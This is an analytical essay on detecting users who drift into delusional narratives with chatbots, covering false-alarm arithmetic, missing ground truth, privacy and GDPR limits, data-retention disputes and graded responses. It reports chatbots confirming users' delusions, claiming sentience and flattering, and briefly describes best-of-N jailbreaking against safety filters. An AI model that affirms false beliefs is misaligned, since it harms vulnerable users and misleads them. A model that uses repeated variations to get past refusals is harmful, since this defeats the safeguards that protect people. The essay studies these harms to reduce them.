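The evidence on narrowing topics is mixed. The most engaged of the Reddit users whom Phadke and colleagues followed took up broader conspiracy topics. A joint narrative can likewise spread into other parts of a person's life. A program that sorts sessions by subject would file the bookkeeper's message to her sister under family and count it as a sign of varied interests, although the narrative may have led her to write it.

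Consistent answers from a chatbot can also mislead a monitor. In one of Şenol's tests, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% over 100 turns, while the textual similarity between repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A monitor that treated similarity as a good sign would have scored the later answers slightly higher. Contradictions within an answer and disagreement between repeated answers became more common, but these measures worsened far less than accuracy did. Şenol suggests that a model can adopt a wrong account of the situation and then reason coherently from it.

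OpenAI's age prediction shows that a company can run a classifier on users' behaviour over time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically moves people to the teen version if its system estimates they are under 18. Constantin reports that the system keeps checking new signals and that misclassified adults can confirm their age through an outside verification company. Those confirmations let OpenAI discover some of its errors, but a user wrongly flagged for delusional belief has no comparable document to show.

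## False alarms, missed cases and missing ground truth

When a condition is rare, even a fairly accurate monitor will be wrong about most of the people it flags. Nobody has published a count of users in harmful joint narratives, but several teams have measured related problems. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who showed signs of serious distress. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic had Claude models rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for "reality distortion potential", the potential to leave the user with false beliefs. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for psychosis that chatbot use had made worse.

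| What the researchers counted | Share | Share of what | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Active users | A week in 2025 | OpenAI |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | Messages | 2025 | OpenAI |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Active users | A week in 2025 | OpenAI |
| Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Active users | A week in 2025 | OpenAI |
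| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | Conversations | 12–19 December 2025 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | Conversations | 12–19 December 2025 | Sharma and colleagues |
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | 0.013% | Mental health patients | December 2022 to April 2026 | Bergson and colleagues |

OpenAI's 0.07% figure, the usual starting point, isn't a base rate for drift. It includes people whose illness has nothing to do with the chatbot, and it would probably miss the bookkeeper, whose messages stay calm. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially. If OpenAI simply counted flagged users, a system that wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users would produce the same figure even if nobody were ill.

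The Claude figures have different problems. The "severe" category includes both replies that confirm a delusion and replies that contain fabricated information. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a severe case rated as moderate counts as agreement. Sharma and colleagues think the 0.048% figure is probably too low, because they could detect a distorted belief only if the user revealed it in the same conversation. Most of the users in question still held the belief when the conversation ended.

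Bergson and colleagues could find a case only if a clinician had mentioned the chatbot in the notes and the patient had a diagnosed psychotic disorder. They found 28 patients, 17 of them in their first psychotic episode. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and put none in their "coauthor" category, where a harmful narrative develops through dialogue. That category is the closest to a joint narrative. Such cases may be rare, or the team may have missed them because clinical notes are a poor record of who first suggested an idea in a chat. A Danish search of nearly 54,000 patients' records, which PsyPost describes, also depended on what staff had written down.

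### Users, conversations and weeks

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's figures. The numbers look similar, but theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of weekly users and of messages.

Suppose 1,000 people each have five conversations a week with a chatbot, and one of them is in a delusional spiral. If the delusion shows in only one of her conversations, it affects 0.1% of users but 0.02% of conversations. If she instead has 50 conversations that week and it shows in all of them, the share of users stays the same, but the share of conversations rises about fiftyfold, to 1%. Nobody can convert Anthropic's figures into a share of users without knowing how many conversations affected people have and how many of those show signs.

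A weekly figure also can't be converted into a yearly one without knowing how many users recur from week to week, which OpenAI hasn't published. If the same people make up its 0.07% every week, the yearly share is also 0.07%. If each week's cases are a new random draw from a fixed set of users, about 3.6% of those users show signs at least once in 52 weeks. The yearly share is presumably between these two figures.

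### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a detector checks 1,000,000 users, of whom 700 (0.07%) are affected. It catches 90% of affected users (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of unaffected users (its false positive rate).

- It correctly flags 630 affected users and misses 70.
- It wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,300 users, which is 9,993 people.
- Of its 10,623 flags, 630 are right, or about 6%.

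In general, with base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and false positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Improving the sensitivity hardly makes flags more accurate. Even if a detector caught all 700 affected users, only 6.5% of its flags would still be correct. The false positive rate matters far more, as the table shows for a detector with 90% sensitivity.

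| Base rate | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9% of flags right | 8% | 47% |
| 0.07% | 6% | 39% | 86% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% | 99% |

The base rate also varies by subject. In the Claude data, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those on software development. A company could get fewer false alarms by monitoring only the riskier subjects, but it would miss the bookkeeper, whose story looks like office work.

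ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). The detector in the example would flag about 9.6 million of them in a single check. If each flag took ten minutes to review, a weekly check would need about 40,000 full-time reviewers.

### Checking again every week

User-level monitoring also has to repeat its checks. If each weekly check has a 1% chance of flagging an unaffected user, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 26 weeks is

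1 − 0.99²⁶ ≈ 23%.

That is about 230,000 of the million users. To keep a user's chance of a false alarm over 26 weeks down to 1%, the weekly false positive rate would have to be about 0.04%.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent from week to week, because whatever confuses a detector one week will often still be there the next. For example, a novelist may write about a conscious machine for months. At the extreme, the detector would flag the same 1% of users every week and nobody else.

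As a less extreme case, suppose 2% of unaffected users have habits that trigger a flag in 40% of weeks, while the rest trigger one in about 0.2% of weeks. The average is still 1% a week, but only about 7% of unaffected users receive a false flag within 26 weeks, instead of 23%. The total number of false flags is the same, and the 2% receive most of them, at about ten each.

Treating repeated flags as confirmation is therefore risky. Suppose the company acts only when a user has three flagged weeks out of 26. With independent errors, this rule would wrongly catch about 0.2% of unaffected users. With the uneven errors just described, it would catch about 2%, nearly all of them people like the novelist. The CUSUM detector has the same weakness, because a persistent error adds up just as a real change does.

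Repetition can also reduce missed cases, but again only if the errors vary. A detector with a 30% chance of flagging an affected user each week would catch 98% of affected users within eleven weeks if its misses were independent. The misses in the bookkeeper's case were not independent, because the sessions scored low for the same reason every time.

A second check on the flagged users can remove many false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones, the original 10,623 flags fall to 567 true ones and about 500 false ones, so 53% of the remaining flags are correct. However, the number of affected users missed rises from 70 to 133.

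But a reviewer who reads the same text as the detector may make the same mistakes. If the second check keeps half of the false flags instead of 5%, only 10% of the remaining flags are right. The second check works best with information the detector didn't have, such as earlier sessions or the user's own answer to a question.

### When a correct alarm comes too late

An alarm in the bookkeeper's eleventh week would be correct but late, because she had already stopped going to work. A system scored only on sensitivity would still get full credit for it. Researchers who look for depression in social media posts score delay in eRisk, a yearly competition that began in 2017. Each system reads a person's posts in order as they are released and decides after each release whether to raise an alarm, which it can't take back.

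The original score is the Early Risk Detection Error, or ERDE, for which lower is better. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) sets out the costs in the first competition. A missed case cost 1 and a false alarm about 0.13, which was the share of depressed people in the test. A correct alarm after *k* posts cost

1 − 1 / (1 + e^(*k* − *o*)),

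where *o* is a deadline, usually 5 or 50 posts. With a deadline of 50, a correct alarm costs 0.05 at the 47th post, 0.5 at the 50th and 0.95 at the 53rd. After that it is practically as bad as a miss. *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (2020) justifies this by the serious consequences of detecting depression late.

In the *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025) acknowledge several flaws, including the abrupt change in score at the deadline. Since 2019 the organisers have also reported a measure that penalises delay more gradually, by multiplying F1 by a speed factor. The factor is 1 if the typical correct alarm comes after one post, 0.97 if it comes after eight and about one half if it comes after 142.

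Under ERDE, flagging everybody at once scores about as well as flagging nobody, because the penalty for a false alarm equals the share of depressed users. In 2025, one run found all the depressed users with a precision of 11%, which is what flagging everybody would give, and scored 0.10 with the 50-post deadline. Another run found only 1% of them and scored 0.11. The best runs scored 0.03.

The run with the highest F1 in 2025 found 94% of the depressed users, and 77% of its alarms were right. Its median correct alarm came after eight posts. Of the 909 people in the test, 102 (11%) were depressed, and these results imply a false positive rate of about 3.6%. But with the same error rates and a base rate of 0.07%, only about 2% of its alarms would be right.

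Eight posts is also surprisingly few when the depressed users' records covered about 1,695 days on average, so the system probably recognised a type of person rather than a change in someone. A drift detector has to recognise the change. Yet an alarm during the bookkeeper's first session, when she only wanted a spreadsheet formula, would get an almost perfect ERDE score.

A score for drift detection would have to measure time from when the user's belief begins to harden and count earlier alarms as false. Someone would have to decide when that happened. In the bookkeeper's case, it could be the fifth session, which was only about tampering, or the eighth, when she added dates from her own life. The deadline for an alarm should probably be set in days rather than messages, since a heavy user can write 50 messages in an afternoon.

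### Who decides which users were affected

All these calculations assume that somebody knows the right answer for each user, called the ground truth, but a transcript often doesn't contain it. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, points out that two users can write similar things when one is calm and flexible and the other is agitated and rigid. Clinicians sometimes find that their highest-risk patients say the least, and patients whose thoughts are hard to follow may be no danger to anyone. The novelist and the other hard cases showed that reading more carefully can't fully solve this problem.

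Even good experts produce uncertain labels. OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health conversations were desirable, and they agreed with each other in 71–77% of cases. A user's state of mind should be harder to judge than a reply, so clinicians would probably agree on it less often.

Users' ratings can't serve as ground truth. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to exchanges with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A user who is pleased to have a suspicion confirmed will rate the confirmation highly.

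The best real transcripts come mostly from people who were harmed and later recognised it. Mills Rodrigo reports that the Human Line Project has collected almost 450 stories of delusional spirals, and notes the selection bias in such submissions. Testing a detector only on harmed users, such as the 19 whose logs Moore and colleagues studied, can measure its sensitivity but not its false positive rate, because the sample includes no unharmed users. Even the measured sensitivity may be misleading, since people who still believe their story have no reason to send it to a support group.

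Adding a sample of ordinary users would fix part of this. If a detector flagged none of 3,000 unaffected people, researchers could be 95% confident that its false positive rate was below 0.1%. But they would need to establish that those people were unaffected, and to include enough novelists, programmers and other heavy users to make the test hard.

Simulated users are appealing for testing because the correct answer is known. The 2026 eRisk competition used language models that played people with set levels of depression. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (Gong and Guecha, 2026) describes the system that placed second among 21 teams. When asked the same question in two sessions, one simulated person denied being hard on herself in one and said she was "definitely harder" on herself in the other. Another had a true score of 6 out of 63, which counts as minimal depression, but the two versions of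 the system gave it scores of 28 and 20, both in the moderate range.

A more basic problem for detecting drift is that these simulated people had a fixed condition, with no changes in their sleep or relationships between sessions. Tests with simulated users also tend to be short. The conversations in SIM-VAIL, an audit of nine chatbots, lasted at most ten turns, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. Morrin suggests checking short tests like these against long, realistic conversations, so evaluators would need access to such conversations.

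### The study that would settle it

The missing evidence would come from a prospective study, which recruits people before anyone knows who will be harmed. Morrin proposes that patients donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to health records. The study would also have to include people who never see a psychiatrist to measure both false alarms and missed cases.

1. **Recruit broadly.** Researchers enrol a wide sample of chatbot users, with extra heavy users, and record their earlier diagnoses and current beliefs.
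2. **Collect whole histories.** Participants agree to share their conversations from every chatbot they use, including the notes in its memory.
3. **Ask about the person.** Every few weeks, participants report how sure they are of important beliefs, whether they would consider counterevidence, how they sleep and whom they see. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research agenda, recommends measuring often enough to catch changes within one person, and recording whether people seek treatment.
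4. **Establish outcomes separately.** Clinicians who haven't seen the detectors' results interview participants and date any change. Health records add hospital admissions, new medication and self-harm.
5. **Test the detectors last.** Researchers fix every threshold in advance, then run the detectors on the transcripts and compare the alarms with the outcomes.

Everyone has to answer the questions in step 3, not only those a detector flags. Suppose the study has 100,000 participants, of whom 70 become affected, and a detector misses seven. If clinicians interviewed 2,000 randomly chosen participants whom it hadn't flagged, they would have only about a 13% chance of finding any of the seven.

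The study would also have to be large. Measuring a sensitivity of around 90% to within ten percentage points takes about 35 affected people, which means 50,000 participants if 0.07% become affected. Many would drop out. The Swedish study *Distinct prosocial behaviors associated with persistent symptom trajectories in psychiatric disorders* sent monthly online questionnaires to 4,484 adults with psychiatric disorders and lost 69.4% of them within a year. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 163,000 people to keep 50,000. The losses would probably not be random either, because someone who comes to believe that strangers are watching her is likely to stop sharing her chats with researchers.

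Researchers who noticed a participant in danger would have to step in, which could change the outcome they were trying to predict. They could reduce this problem by recording what each detector would have flagged before anyone intervened.

No study with all these features appears to be under way. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, says a shortage of long-term chat records keeps clinicians from studying effects over weeks and months. In October 2026, Bergson and colleagues were still calling for prospective studies with chat logs.

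The nearest project is a study that the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford University planned to start in 2026. According to UCSF (2026), the researchers will compare the chat logs of patients with mental illness to their psychiatric histories and treatment records, and look for markers that could predict a crisis. Such a marker would be useful even if chatbots don't cause psychosis. Karthik Sarma, one of the researchers, has a patient whose frequent showers are a warning sign of mania but don't cause it. Because the study covers only patients, however, it can't show how often the same markers appear in the chats of people who are well.

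## What following users over months costs in privacy

Researchers can ask volunteers for their chat histories, but a monitor built into a chatbot would track every user, and nearly all of them are well. The argument for monitoring them anyway has four premises.

1. Some harms show only across sessions.
2. A company can't detect those harms without keeping something from earlier sessions.
3. It can keep little enough for the intrusion to be acceptable.
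4. The benefit outweighs the remaining cost.

### Whether detection needs a record

The documented cases only modestly support the idea that some harms are visible only across sessions. Allan Brooks had two exchanges in his second week that would have alarmed a stranger. A company with good session-level classifiers might catch most cases like his without keeping a file on anyone.

But people like Brooks may be overrepresented among the known cases because their chats are so striking. Someone whose every session looks ordinary is less likely to be noticed. No session-level classifier can distinguish the bookkeeper's message to her sister from the same message sent by a woman with good reason to send it. Harm is therefore possible even when every session looks ordinary, but nobody knows whether such cases make up a tenth of the total or most of it. That share largely determines how much user-level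 monitoring could add.

Detecting harms that develop across sessions requires a record of earlier ones. If nothing from a user's fourth session is kept, a judgement about the tenth can't take it into account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues the same about cyberattacks spread over many sessions.

A better objection is that a company can prevent harm without detecting it in any particular user. It can train a chatbot to flatter less, or store the chatbot's objections alongside the user's claims. Such changes might protect the bookkeeper without anyone knowing about her. They can also be very effective. When researchers replayed real chats, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o. But the delusions in those chats were obvious from the text. The bookkeeper asked for a table and a timeline, which a well-behaved chatbot would make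 for almost anyone, so a safer general style would probably have helped her less than some knowledge of her earlier sessions.

### How little a company can keep

A company may end up keeping more user data than it promised. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that in 2025 a court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. A company can also change its policy or find a new use for records it collected for safety.

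Technical limits are harder to undo than promises. OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their prompts or its replies. Notes that have already expired are also safe from a later court order.

The same limits also make slow drift harder to detect. A 30-day window would have covered all 21 days of Brooks's spiral but only the last three of the bookkeeper's ten sessions. The eleven dated logs in Moore and colleagues' collection each span at least 346 days, so the window would cover less than a tenth of each. The third premise is therefore most convincing for fast spirals, where user-level monitoring is least needed.

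### Four costs

**Storage** exposes users even if nobody at the company looks at the record. Thieves can steal it and courts can demand it, and both can get more if the company keeps records longer. A long history also contains information about other people. The bookkeeper's history mentions her manager and sister, though neither agreed to the chatbot's terms.

**Human access** is a separate loss of privacy from storage, because a company can store conversations that no employee reads. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, only a small set of approved reviewers can access the business customers' data it keeps under its 30-day rule, and their software prevents copying and logs every access. Reviewers don't always work for the chatbot company. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* mentions an outside review platform that receives flagged content and keeps samples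 during the review. A reviewer checking one flagged session might read about one evening of a user's life, but judging drift would mean reading about months of it. If most flags are wrong, most of the users whose months of conversations are read will be well.

**Inference about mental health** creates information the user never gave. The bookkeeper doesn't tell the chatbot that she is delusional, and she doesn't believe she is. If a score labeling her delusional got out, it could harm her in a custody dispute or a job application, whether or not it was correct. The company can't solve this by removing her name, because a monitor has to link the score to her account to act on it.

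**Chilled speech** means that people say less because someone may be listening. The clearest evidence comes from health clinics rather than chatbots. In a study published in 2002, Reddy, Fleming and Swain surveyed girls under 18 at family-planning clinics in Wisconsin. 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment, if the clinic had to tell their parents that they were seeking prescribed contraceptives. The girls were predicting their own behavior, and being found out by a parent is more frightening than being monitored by a classifier. Still, the result suggests that fear of who might find out can keep people from getting help.

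Self-censorship would also make the monitor less accurate, because people who know about it can learn to sound calm. Secret monitoring could also strengthen a user's belief that she is being persecuted. If the bookkeeper found out that a company had been keeping a secret file on her state of mind, she would have real evidence that somebody was watching her.

### Whether the benefit is worth it

In the earlier example, a detector checked a million users, correctly flagged 630 and wrongly flagged 9,993. Suppose the company's response helps one in ten of the correctly flagged users, or 63 people. For each person helped, the company would monitor about 15,900 users and wrongly flag about 160.

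Monitoring could cancel this gain if it made users less willing to speak openly. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1,500 in a million. If monitoring led 5% of them to keep quiet, 75 people would miss a chance to be directed to help, more than the 63 whom monitoring helped. The 5% and the rate behind the 63 are both invented, and nobody has measured either for a chatbot. The comparison only shows that a small deterrent effect on a larger group can outweigh a real benefit to a smaller one.

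Supporters can reply that a wrong flag need not do much harm. 160 wrong flags for each person helped may be acceptable if the only effect is that the chatbot answers more carefully for a few weeks, but they are not acceptable if each one lets a stranger read months of private conversation. The fourth premise is therefore much easier to defend for automatic monitoring with mild consequences than for monitoring that leads to human review or a call to relatives or the police.

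### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes monitoring for drift hard to justify without the user's agreement, though it doesn't forbid it. Its definition of profiling includes automated predictions about a person's health. Companies may process health data, which the GDPR treats as a special category, only under one of a short list of exceptions.

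Under EU law, a score for delusional belief is very likely health data, even if it is only a guess. In the 2024 *Lindenapotheke* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines is health data even when it is only probable that the customer is the person who will take them. A score that estimates someone's mental state is more directly about health than such an order.

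Three of the exceptions could be relevant. Explicit consent is the simplest, but users can withdraw it at any time, including in the middle of a spiral. The exception for protecting someone's vital interests applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and most people with a false belief are still legally capable. The third exception covers reasons of substantial public interest, which need a basis in EU or national law. Britain, which kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, has a law that allows the use of such data to safeguard adults at risk. But it requires reasonable cause to suspect that the particular adult is at risk, so it is better suited to following up a warning sign than to screening everybody for one.

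Purpose limitation is a further obstacle. Under the GDPR, a company must collect data for stated purposes and may not reuse them in incompatible ways. The bookkeeper typed her first message to get a spreadsheet formula. Assessing her sanity with it eleven weeks later is a very different purpose, and the GDPR requires companies to weigh how sensitive the data are and how the new use could affect the person. The same principle should stop a company from using a safety record to choose advertisements. The law also bars companies from keeping data longer than their purpose requires, but it sets no fixed period, so a company looking for drift over a year could honestly say that it needs to keep the data for a year.

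The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Showing a helpline banner probably has no such effect, but closing an account someone depends on might. The restriction may still apply if a person simply approves whatever the software recommends. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself such a decision when a lender relied heavily on it. For decisions based on health data, the company needs explicit consent or a public-interest law, along with safeguards for the user.

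Because of these rules, Facebook left out the EU when it expanded a similar system, its automated detection of suicidal posts, in 2017. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the GDPR also makes it awkward for European businesses to approve a chatbot provider's storage of their data.

Regulators have asked companies both to protect users and to explain how they use people's data. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the maker of the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to report how they monitor for negative effects and how they use or share personal information from conversations. A company that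 monitored its users more closely would be better able to show how it watches for harm, but it would also have to explain more uses of their personal information.

### The dispute over business data

In 2026 companies argued publicly about how much data they must store to monitor users across sessions, but the argument was about business customers and deliberate misuse. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days' data retention for its strongest models, even for organisations that had zero-retention agreements. One reason was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Consumer plans were unaffected because Anthropic already kept those conversations for safety purposes.

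According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of its data retention rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, wouldn't run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its secret questions. Axios reported that Anthropic, in an August risk report, predicted the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it essential. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing as a way to monitor use without requiring data retention. The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule, and Anthropic confirmed the plan, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it was ready, eligible customers would get zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1.

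| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the conversations | Anthropic or, on some cloud services, the customer's cloud environment | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Eligible customers can add their own | The customer, for content that OpenAI stores | The customer, if it chooses this option |
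| What an alert contains | Approved staff can open the flagged conversation | OpenAI sees the category and severity | A "Safety Case" without prompts or replies |
| Who investigates | Anthropic's reviewers | The customer, which may share content with OpenAI | The customer's security team |

Both newer systems have moved beyond the announcement stage. OpenAI's developer documentation now lists zero retention with Private Safety Processing as an option and refers to the technical white paper the company had promised for September. Anthropic opened a public beta on 23 November. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, explains that a customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Support for Microsoft's cloud service was still to come, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*.

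OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are closer than their announcements suggest. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after giving notice. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. Under a separate arrangement for severe risks, its staff may read what the classifiers flag. Anthropic has moved the data to the customer but still has software analyse a rolling window of it.

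*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it", because the monitoring software has to unlock the content to scan it. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

Neither system would help the bookkeeper, even if her firm had bought it. Anthropic's system looks for things like attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. OpenAI's doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

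The division of work is also hard to copy for consumers. A bank can hold its own records and have its security team investigate an alert, but a consumer who holds the records is also the person whose judgement is in doubt. Alerting a relative instead would avoid that problem but breach the user's privacy, and in the bookkeeper's case the obvious relative is the sister she has just pushed away.

### Designs for consumers

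A consumer product could make its safety records expire, as OpenAI's safety summaries do. About three weeks separate the bookkeeper's seventh and eighth sessions, so a note that expired after 14 days would be gone before she added dates from her own life to the log. A 30-day note that every related session renewed would last through her final session. But renewal would also give the novelist a permanent record, because she never stops writing about her machine. A fixed maximum, such as six months, would prevent that. Alternatively, the product could give older sessions less weight. If a session's score lost half its weight every 30 days, it would still have about 17% of its original weight after 77 days.

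A company could also keep scores and delete the text. Anthropic similarly keeps the results of its safety classifiers for business customers with zero retention, though it doesn't normally store their prompts and replies. The scores would contain nothing about the bookkeeper's sister, but they would still contain the inference about the bookkeeper's own mental health, which may be the most damaging part of the record. Without the text, she couldn't show that the scores were wrong. A company may also keep scores longer than text. Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025 allowed it to keep the text of a flagged conversation for two years and its scores for seven.

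Running the analysis on the user's phone or computer would keep the record there, and any warning could go only to her. Apple checks children's messages for nudity this way, without learning the result. The privacy gain would be smaller for a chatbot, because the company's servers already process every message. A model small enough to run on a phone would also probably be less accurate, and it would miss sessions on other devices unless they shared the record. If the model reported to the company, the company would be using the user's own device to monitor her. Apple dropped a plan to check photos for child abuse images before they were uploaded to its cloud, after security researchers warned that governments could demand searches for other material.

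Special hardware can give similar protection on a company's servers. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk abstract, the OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes combining confidential computing with remote attestation. Confidential computing isolates data in a part of the machine that its operator can't read, and remote attestation lets outsiders verify what software is running there. Tetali lists appeals among the remaining challenges. A reviewer who can't see the conversation has little basis for overturning a wrong flag unless the user chooses to share the conversation.

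Aggregate analysis avoids individual flags altogether. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described the best-known example, Clio, in 2024. It works in four steps.

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model gives each group a title and a description, again without private details.
4. Analysts see only groups that include enough different users and conversations.

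Clio could show Anthropic that more people were discussing secret discoveries after a model update, but not which of them needed help. Its minimum group size also hides stories that only one person has. The bookkeeper's sessions would probably disappear into a large group about invoices. Because Clio groups conversations rather than following people, it would miss drift unless the company first linked each user's sessions. Linking them would bring back some of the storage that Clio avoids.

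The protection also depends on who is using the tool. Anthropic's safety staff used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam and then removed them, so the company could trace a pattern back to accounts when it wanted to.

Finally, a company could let users see the monitoring and decline it. A visible record lets someone correct a mistake, for example by explaining that she is writing a novel. But if only 20% of affected users agreed to monitoring, a detector that caught 90% of them would find just 18% of all affected users. People might agree more readily while they are well, especially if they have been ill before and know their own warning signs. They could also ask for a delay before monitoring stops, so that they couldn't switch it off when they are most unwell. However, that delay would conflict with the GDPR right to withdraw consent at any time.

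### Deleted and temporary chats

A memory or a safety score can outlast the chat it came from, but a user who deletes a chat probably expects its consequences to disappear too. The table shows what each design would have to do to meet that expectation.

| Design | After the user deletes a chat | During a temporary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring notes | Delete or rewrite every note that drew on it | Write no note |
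| Scores without text | Delete its score and recalculate any total | Keep no score after the chat closes |
| On-device analysis | Erase the local results as well | Analyse only while the chat is open |
| Aggregate analysis | Leave it out of future counts | Leave it out, unless the user has agreed |
| Monitoring by choice | Show that the related record has gone | Pause, unless the user has chosen otherwise |

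A company that stores only a user's running total can't always correct it after the user deletes a session. Under the CUSUM rule with an allowance of 0.25, for example, a session that scores 0.4 raises the total from zero to 0.15, and a second session that scores 0.05 brings it back to zero. If the user deletes the second session, the total should return to 0.15, but the company can't work that out from the zero alone. To honour the deletion, it would have to keep every session's score, which is more data than a single running total.

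These rules would let someone hide a harmful narrative by developing it entirely in temporary chats. A company could still check each chat while it was open and respond to an immediate danger, but it couldn't connect one chat with the next. OpenAI and Google may currently keep temporary chats only for periods too short to reveal months of drift. Extending those periods a little would weaken a promise to every user without helping much to find people like the bookkeeper.

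## What to do when a user seems to be drifting

Detecting drift only helps if the company then does something about it, and the options range from slightly more careful replies to a call to the police. A response is worth using when the good it does for affected users outweighs the harm it does to everyone else who gets flagged. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user is affected, *e* the chance that the response helps such a user, *B* the benefit to someone it helps, and *C* the cost to someone who was well all along. The company should act if

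*p* > *C* / (*C* + *eB*).

Suppose that getting someone out of a delusional spiral does 100 times as much good as bothering a well user does harm. If a response helps half of affected users, the company should use it once it is 2% sure that a user is affected. If the response helps one in ten, the company should be at least 9% sure. In the earlier example, where about 6% of flags were right, the company should use the first response on flagged users but not the second. Some responses may also do affected users more harm than good, which makes *eB* negative. The company should not use those responses, however sure it is that a user is affected.

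The table lists nine responses, ordered roughly by how intrusive they are. Nobody has measured their downsides for chatbot users, so the last column is based on judgement.

| Response | What it costs a user who is well | What should come first |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious model | Stiffer replies for a while | A weak flag |
| Correcting or dropping a memory | A useful note may vanish | A weak flag for adding context, a stronger one for deleting |
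| Fresh session | Explaining things again | A weak flag in a long thread |
| Break reminder | A moment's irritation | Long use alone |
| Direct question | Some awkwardness | Signs in more than one session |
| Human review | A stranger reads private chats | Strong signs, or any sign of danger to life |
| Trusted contact | A friend or relative learns of the suspicion | A reviewer's judgement, and the user's earlier consent |
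| Suspension | The loss of a tool, or of a companion | Evidence that continued use is itself dangerous |
| Police | A frightening and possibly dangerous visit | A credible threat to someone's life |

### A more careful chatbot

The mildest response changes only the model or its instructions. OpenAI's safety summaries work this way, and the company said in September 2025 that it would pass sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before they reply. When *DelusionEval* replayed real chats, longer reasoning cut GPT-5.4's claims of sentience from 13.9% of replies to 9.5%, and its false claims about its own abilities from 5.1% to 1.4%. In a crisis, it made little difference to how often the model discouraged self-harm (from 70.0% to 71.1% of cases) or violence (from 51.0% to 47.9%). The choice of model mattered far more, since GPT-4o discouraged violence in only 7.2% of cases.

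A company can also keep the same model and remind it to stay grounded. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, tested this on nine invented personas, each of whom had three 12-turn conversations with a chatbot. The chatbot received grounding prompts at intervals in one conversation, a single safety instruction in another, and neither in the third. Language models then scored, from −1 to 4, how far the chatbot had confirmed the persona's unsupported beliefs.

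Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention. The significance test (*p* = 0.0078) implies that eight of the nine personas' conversations improved. But the single instruction did about as well, with a difference of 0.03 points between the two. The confidence interval makes a true difference much above 0.2 points unlikely.

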